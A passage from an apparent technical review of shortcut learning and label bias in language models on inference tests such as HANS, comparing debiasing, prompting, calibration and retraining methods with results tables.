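The study of probability operators by Hasan and colleagues, also from July 2026, tested models on 14,320 questions about inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". It used a stricter summary measure called the competence floor, which is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is right and its accuracy on questions where "no" is right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, however many of the questions have that answer.

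The table shows how much the results depend on whether the test includes negated questions, such as "Is it false that...?", or only ordinary ones.

| Model | All questions, "yes" right | All questions, "no" right | Ordinary, "yes" right | Ordinary, "no" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 87% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | 99% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 59% | 77% | 81% | 83% |
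| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% | 100% | 3% |

Gemma 4 31B had the highest overall score of all 29 models, but this was still only 67% because of its errors on negated questions. It answered almost all ordinary questions correctly, with no accuracy gap between the answers. Gemma 4 31B and the two Claude models each scored at least 60 points lower on one negated wording, "Does it not follow that...?", than on the others. A reader can take this wording, like "Is it not correct that...?", as an invitation to agree, so some of those errors may reflect the phrasing more than weak logic. Qwen3 0.6B instead scored low because it answered "yes" to almost every ordinary question.

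Only nine models scored above 50% on both labels. This is a demanding standard because the lower accuracy equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. A model can tell valid inferences from invalid ones and still fall short because it favours one answer, as GPT-5.4-mini did with 46% and 80%. The average of the two accuracies was above 50% for 23 of the 29 models, even with step-by-step reasoning mostly switched off, though several only barely exceeded it.

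### Measuring several cues at once

HANS varies the label and keeps one cue fixed. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated three cues. They asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs such as two rivers by length or two cities by population. These cues could lead a model to pick the item named first, the more famous one, or the one whose name is more closely associated with words like "longest".

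The researchers also asked each model for the figures themselves, to check whether it had the information needed to answer correctly. They then selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, whatever the other cues and the model's own figures indicated. Fame and order therefore vary independently, so a preference for the first item named can't be mistaken for an effect of fame.

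Their measure is a ratio, accuracy when a cue points to the right answer divided by accuracy when it points to the wrong one. If A is the average of those two accuracies and R is the ratio, the corresponding difference is

D = 2A(R − 1)/(R + 1).

For fame, R was about 1.1 to 1.25, which would be a difference of about 7 to 16 points at an average accuracy of 70%. Association with words like "longest" had a slightly smaller effect. Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model, and in Qwen3-1.7B R was almost 2. If that model's average accuracy was near 50%, it was right about 67% of the time when the larger item was in its preferred position and 33% when it wasn't.

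The effect of a model's own knowledge grew with size, to a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models. Greater knowledge does not fully explain this growth. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate figures than some much bigger models but compared the items less accurately, because they often followed a cue that contradicted their own figures. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to rely on their figures when those were accurate and on the cues otherwise. Lehmann and colleagues found no such pattern in the smallest models.

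## Reducing the shortcut and checking the fix

A fix should raise accuracy on the disfavoured label (N) without lowering accuracy on the favoured label (H) by nearly as much. The accuracy decline (D) alone can't show this, because it falls by 20 points whether N rises by 20 or H drops by 20. Evaluations of a fix should therefore report H, N and overall accuracy (A) before and after it.

*UNMASK* compares several ways to debias a BERT model trained on MNLI. LEACE erases the directions in the model's representations that encode known cues. Product of experts trains the model alongside a small model given only the cues, so the main model gains little by learning what the cues already predict. The version in the table also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. "Just train twice" repeats the training with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. The HANS results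 are averages over three runs. D and most of the entailment figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Entailment (H) | Non-entailment (N) | Overall (A) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 5% | 52% | 94 |
| Weighted product of experts | 93% | 37% | 65% | 57 |
| Just train twice | 85% | 31% | 58% | 54 |
| LEACE | 72% | 40% | 57% | 32 |

The weighted product of experts is a better fix than LEACE, although LEACE has by far the smallest accuracy decline between labels. LEACE raised accuracy by 35 points on non-entailment but lowered it by 27 points on entailment and about 15 points on ordinary MNLI. *UNMASK* reports entailment accuracy above 97% for every method except LEACE, but its averages imply lower figures for the other two fixes in the table. On RoBERTa, LEACE eliminated a 48-point decline, but overall accuracy fell from 74% to 72%.

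### Changing the prompt

Sun and colleagues reasoned that if tuning had linked task, cue and label, removing one of these from the prompt should weaken the link. The cue is part of the test items, so it has to stay. They varied the other two, using ChatGPT and these kinds of prompt:

- **Manual prompts** describe the task for every item, for example by asking whether the sentences show entailment.
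- **Minimal prompts** give only "Sentence 1", "Sentence 2" and "Label", with no description of the task.
- **Symbolic labels** replace "yes" and "no" with arbitrary codes, such as A4 and B6.
- **Mixed prompts** are minimal prompts with symbolic labels, except that the first solved example comes with an instruction explaining what the codes mean.
- **Mixed labels** use the minimal format but vary the labels of the solved examples. An entailment may have the label "Yes", "True", A4 or 7X, and any label from the right set counts as correct.

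The table gives overall accuracy on HANS, followed by D. "None" means that D was zero or negative.

| Prompt | 4 examples | 8 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, yes/no | 72.4%, 20.3 | 72.9%, 23.3 | 72.7%, 26.7 |
| Minimal, yes/no | 70.0%, 18.8 | 68.1%, 29.4 | 74.7%, 15.0 |
| Manual, A4/B6 | 44.7%, none | 63.1%, none | 74.5%, 1.0 |
| Minimal, A4/B6 | 58.1%, none | 62.4%, 6.0 | 69.9%, 0.6 |
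| Mixed prompts | 73.7%, none | 71.1%, 1.4 | 73.3%, 6.6 |
| Mixed labels | 53.2%, none | 69.0%, none | 74.2%, none |

With four examples, minimal prompts with codes removed the decline mostly by making ChatGPT bad at the task. Its accuracy averaged only 52.8% over several pairs of codes, so it had hardly learned what the codes meant. Mixed prompts avoid this problem because one instruction is enough to explain the codes.

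With eight examples, switching from manual to mixed prompts stopped ChatGPT from favouring "entailment" but did not make it better at telling the labels apart. Non-entailment accuracy rose from 61% to 70%, while entailment accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. The criterion moved from −0.37 to about zero, and sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.30 to 1.11. With four examples, the switch raised overall accuracy by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

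The results on the other two tasks are better. On the PAWS paraphrase test with four examples, mixed prompts raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 69% to 82% and lowered it on duplicates only from 90% to 88%. Overall accuracy rose from 79.5% to 85.3%, but with 150 items per label, the margin of error on that gain is about ±6 points, assuming the two results are independent. On the SST-2 film reviews, overall accuracy rose from 87.8% to 95.7% and the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.1, with gains on both labels. This is a real improvement in sentiment classification but weak evidence about shortcuts, because words such as "movie" are a doubtful cue for sentiment.

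Sun and colleagues also tried telling ChatGPT to "consider the actual semantics and do not focus on the word overlaps". This warning hardly reduced the decline, and with few examples it lowered overall accuracy. However, they added it only to mixed prompts, where little decline remained, so its effect on an ordinary yes/no prompt could be larger.

### A broken link or a lost preference for "yes"

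With yes/no answers and up to 32 examples, removing the task description did not reduce the accuracy decline, although it should have if tuning links task, cue and label. The decline averaged 23 points both with and without the description over the four numbers of examples tested. Changing only the answer words reduced the decline to 1 point or less every time.

A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT tends to answer "yes" to this kind of question, which it can't do when the answers are A4 and B6. This would also explain why the decline grew when a larger share of the mixed labels were ordinary words.

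A fixed preference for the word "yes" does not fully explain the decline. With 64 examples and yes/no answers, the decline was 24.8 points with the task description and only 2.4 without it. The answer words were the same, so the description must have affected the decline. That fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a tendency to agree when asked a question, since the minimal prompt contains no question.

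Running the same prompts on a control set of items with little overlap would help separate these explanations. If the codes weaken a link between overlap and entailment, they should reduce D more on HANS than on the control set. If they only remove a preference for "yes", they should reduce D by about the same amount on both. Sun and colleagues had no control set, so their results show that the prompt affects the decline, but not whether it affects the shortcut.

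Models can also favor some arbitrary labels over others. Reif and Schwartz looked at 18 tasks whose labels were interchangeable, such as the letters of multiple-choice options. Models were usually less biased on these than on the full set of tasks, but instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples were often more biased. A tester who uses codes as labels should therefore run each pair of codes both ways, so that A4 means entailment in half the runs and non-entailment in the other half.

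### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model work through a problem in writing before it answers. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but their HANS results are mixed. The table shows some of the changes when they added "Let's think step by step" and a request for an analysis to a prompt without examples.

| Model and HANS subset | Entailment | Non-entailment | Overall | D |
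|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, constituent | 97% → 96% | 80% → 94% | 88% → 95% | 17 → 2 |
| GPT-4, subsequence | 96% → 98% | 74% → 61% | 85% → 80% | 22 → 37 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, subsequence | 100% → 53% | 6% → 57% | 53% → 55% | 94 → −4 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, subsequence | 88% → 47% | 48% → 76% | 68% → 61% | 40 → −29 |
| Mistral-7B, subsequence | 58% → 84% | 74% → 64% | 66% → 74% | −16 → 20 |

The first row shows a good fix. GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes on non-entailment and hardly any more on entailment. The same prompt made GPT-4 worse on the subsequence items.

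LLaMA2-Chat-13B shows why the rule matters. Its 94-point decline disappeared, but its overall accuracy rose by only 2 points and stayed close to chance. The model had gone from accepting nearly everything to something like guessing, and D alone would have made this look like a complete fix. Conversely, Mistral-7B improved even though its D moved further from zero.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy in 12 of the 24 combinations of the main test's eight models and the three HANS subsets, and lowered it in the other 12. It helped more reliably on MNLI items with an irrelevant negation added, where seven of the eight models improved. GPT-4's accuracy on those items rose only from 54% to 58%, still far below the 81% it scored on ordinary MNLI items with the same prompt.

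Written reasoning does not always help, because the shortcut can appear in the reasoning itself. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro generated the explanation that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea, that the professor recommended the bankers". This explanation relied on the words the two sentences share, although in the premise it is the manager who recommended the bankers.

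Scoring the reasoning automatically does not reliably catch this. Yuan and colleagues used an NLI model to look for contradictions between a model's reasoning steps. GPT-4 got every non-entailment item in the word-overlap subset right, but only 11% of its explanations passed the check. A sound explanation of why a hypothesis doesn't follow has to restate both the premise and the hypothesis, and the checker may have counted the conflict between them as a contradiction in the reasoning.

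These models were prompted to reason, whereas current reasoning models are trained to do it. Some of the latter are close to perfect on other tests of logical inference, so the failures in the table are a poor guide to how such models would do on HANS.

### Calibrating the answers

Calibration leaves the prompt and the model alone and corrects the probabilities of the answer words. For each item, let

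s = log p(yes) − log p(no).

The model normally answers "yes" when s is above 0. After calibration it answers "yes" when s is above b, an estimate of how far it leans towards "yes" regardless of the item. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate b:

- **Contextual calibration** averages the probabilities the model gives to each answer on content-free placeholders such as "N/A".
- **Domain-context calibration** uses random words from the task's texts instead.
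- **Leave-one-out calibration**, which Reif and Schwartz introduced, uses the solved examples in the prompt. It removes each example in turn and has the model answer it with the help of the others. It averages the resulting probabilities within each label first, so an uneven mix of labels doesn't distort the estimate.
- **RBCorr** uses a separate sample of real items with equal numbers for each label. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, subtract each answer's average log probability on this sample from its log probability on every test item. They found that 100 items were generally enough.

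With two answers and a fixed prompt, each of the four methods shifts every item's score by a constant amount. The shift can't change how the model ranks items by likelihood of entailment, so it moves the criterion but leaves sensitivity the same. The next table applies this to the 2024 zero-shot results, assuming the standard signal detection model and a calibration that moves the criterion exactly to zero.

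| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Overall | Both labels after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 68% | 35% | 51% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 85% | 59% | 72% | 74% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 100% | 45% | 73% | 93% |

D would be zero for all three models, but only Flan-T5 would improve much. It seems to tell the labels apart well but put the threshold in the wrong place. Its perfect entailment score makes the 93% a rough estimate. Alpaca has almost no sensitivity to the difference between the labels, so calibration would help it little.

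Correcting a model's label bias can raise its accuracy a lot or only a little. Bhatt and Ivanova tested the base model Llama 3.1 8B on simple yes/no reading questions, such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after travelling to the park. Its accuracy was 59%, and its bias score corresponds to an accuracy gap of 82 points between the two labels, the largest possible at that accuracy. Correction raised accuracy to 88% and reduced the gap to about 2 points. On MNLI, where the same model had never answered "contradiction", correction removed about two thirds of the measured bias but raised accuracy only from 49% to 59%.

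Reif and Schwartz got the best calibration results from the leave-one-out method when the prompt had 8 or 16 examples. Domain-context calibration mostly failed to help instruction-tuned models in that setting. Even with the best method, accuracy still differed considerably between labels on some tasks.

When calibrating to reduce a shortcut, the most important choice is which items to use. Every HANS item has the cue, so calibrating on HANS brings D close to zero whether the cue or a general preference caused the decline. But items without the cue may need a different threshold, and calibrating on HANS can then create a gap between labels on those items. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1.28 everywhere, a criterion of −0.41 on items with high overlap and a criterion of zero on other items. Calibrating on HANS would equalize accuracy between labels on the high-overlap items, but on the others it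 would change accuracy from 74% on both labels to 59% on entailment and 85% on non-entailment.

Calibrating on the control set instead removes the general preference and leaves the effect of the cue, so any decline that remains on HANS would point to a shortcut. This would be weak evidence by itself, because corrections often fail to transfer for other reasons. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one dataset to another with the same kind of question, it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction in only 22% of cases. For transfers between models or prompts, the figure was about 10%. All these methods need the probabilities of the answer words, which developers of commercial models don't always provide.

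### Changing the training

Only further training can change what the model itself has learned. The most direct method is to add training examples that contradict the cue, though when McCoy and colleagues tried this, BERT partly learned the examples' templates instead. Product-of-experts training, which changes the training method without adding examples, raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy by nearly 13 points and lowered its MNLI accuracy by just over 1 point, but the model still got 63% of the non-entailment items wrong. RoBERTa with ordinary training got only about 50% of them wrong, so switching to a better pretrained model helped more than debiasing the weaker one.

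*UNMASK* also measured dependence on the cues directly. It had a language model edit the cue out of an item while trying to keep the item's label, then recorded how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue fell. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups made this drop 62% smaller. But the retraining also lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points, and any gain in robustness did not make up for the loss. A smaller drop may partly reflect lower confidence in every answer, so this measure can't replace H and N either.

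In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the cues from instruction-tuning data. They first tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture that included 10,000 examples each from MNLI and Quora Question Pairs, and used an automatic method to find the cues it had picked up. The model then rewrote some of the examples until each value of a cue appeared about equally often with every label. For example, if negation words mostly occurred in negative reviews, it reworded some positive ones to include a negation without changing the sentiment. Finally, they tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten data.

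Their stated goal is an information gain of zero, meaning that knowing the cue does not reduce uncertainty about the label. Information gain is averaged over the whole dataset, so a rare cue adds little to it. In MNLI, full overlap predicts entailment 89% of the time, but so few pairs have it that its information gain is only about 0.006 bits. In practice, the method requires equal counts for each value of the cue, which is much stricter.

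The gains were modest. The table gives overall accuracy after tuning on the original and on the rewritten data.

| Model | HANS | PAWS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% → 72.3% | 62.2% → 65.3% | 84.3% → 83.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5% → 67.0% | 57.1% → 60.5% | 76.2% → 75.7% |

Gemma improved when tuned on data that Llama had rewritten, so the benefit does not depend on a model rewriting its own examples. The comparison is close to the test of skewed against balanced tuning data that would help settle what causes the shortcut, but Sun, Ding and colleagues did not publish accuracy for each label or use a control set. They showed that Llama less often gave the right answer a very low probability on HANS non-entailments, which suggests that N rose. If N rose by more than about 6 points, H must have fallen.

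**Inoculation prompting** keeps the skewed training data but changes the instructions. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The researchers added a sentence to each training prompt saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, and left it out when they tested the model. The idea is that if the training prompt already states the pattern, the model is less likely to learn to apply it when the prompt doesn't mention it.

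On test reviews with the opposite correlation, the best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted cue, and even the worst did substantially better than a warning given only at test time. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit doesn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

Because the test reversed the correlation, following the cue always lowered accuracy. The result is therefore closer to N than to a balanced score, and a model that had learned to give ambiance reviews lower scores would have done well. There is no sign that this happened, but a test set in which ambiance was unrelated to the score would have ruled it out.

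Inoculation also has practical limits. The tester has to know the cue in advance, and the wording can matter a great deal. In another task, one of the best prompts was an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the method much less effective. The sentiment model also relied more on ambiance when instructed to at test time, so the training had not removed the association. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only with supervised fine-tuning, and they did not test it on NLI. To apply it to word overlap, the tester would tell the model during training that a hypothesis made up of the premise's words is usually entailed.

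### Fixes that work on one side only

Without a two-sided test, a fix can look successful when it only makes a model more cautious. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where a hidden constraint applies, as in the car-wash problem. On the paired questions of CORE-100, the same prompt lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04, equivalent to losing 2 points of average accuracy. These two results come from different sets of questions, but in a planned comparison of three prompts on four models, only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity.

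Grading can also hide the problem. When Li and colleagues gave a language-model judge the constraint, it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong on the questions where the constraint had been removed. A tester who relied on that judge would reject a model that answered the changed questions correctly.
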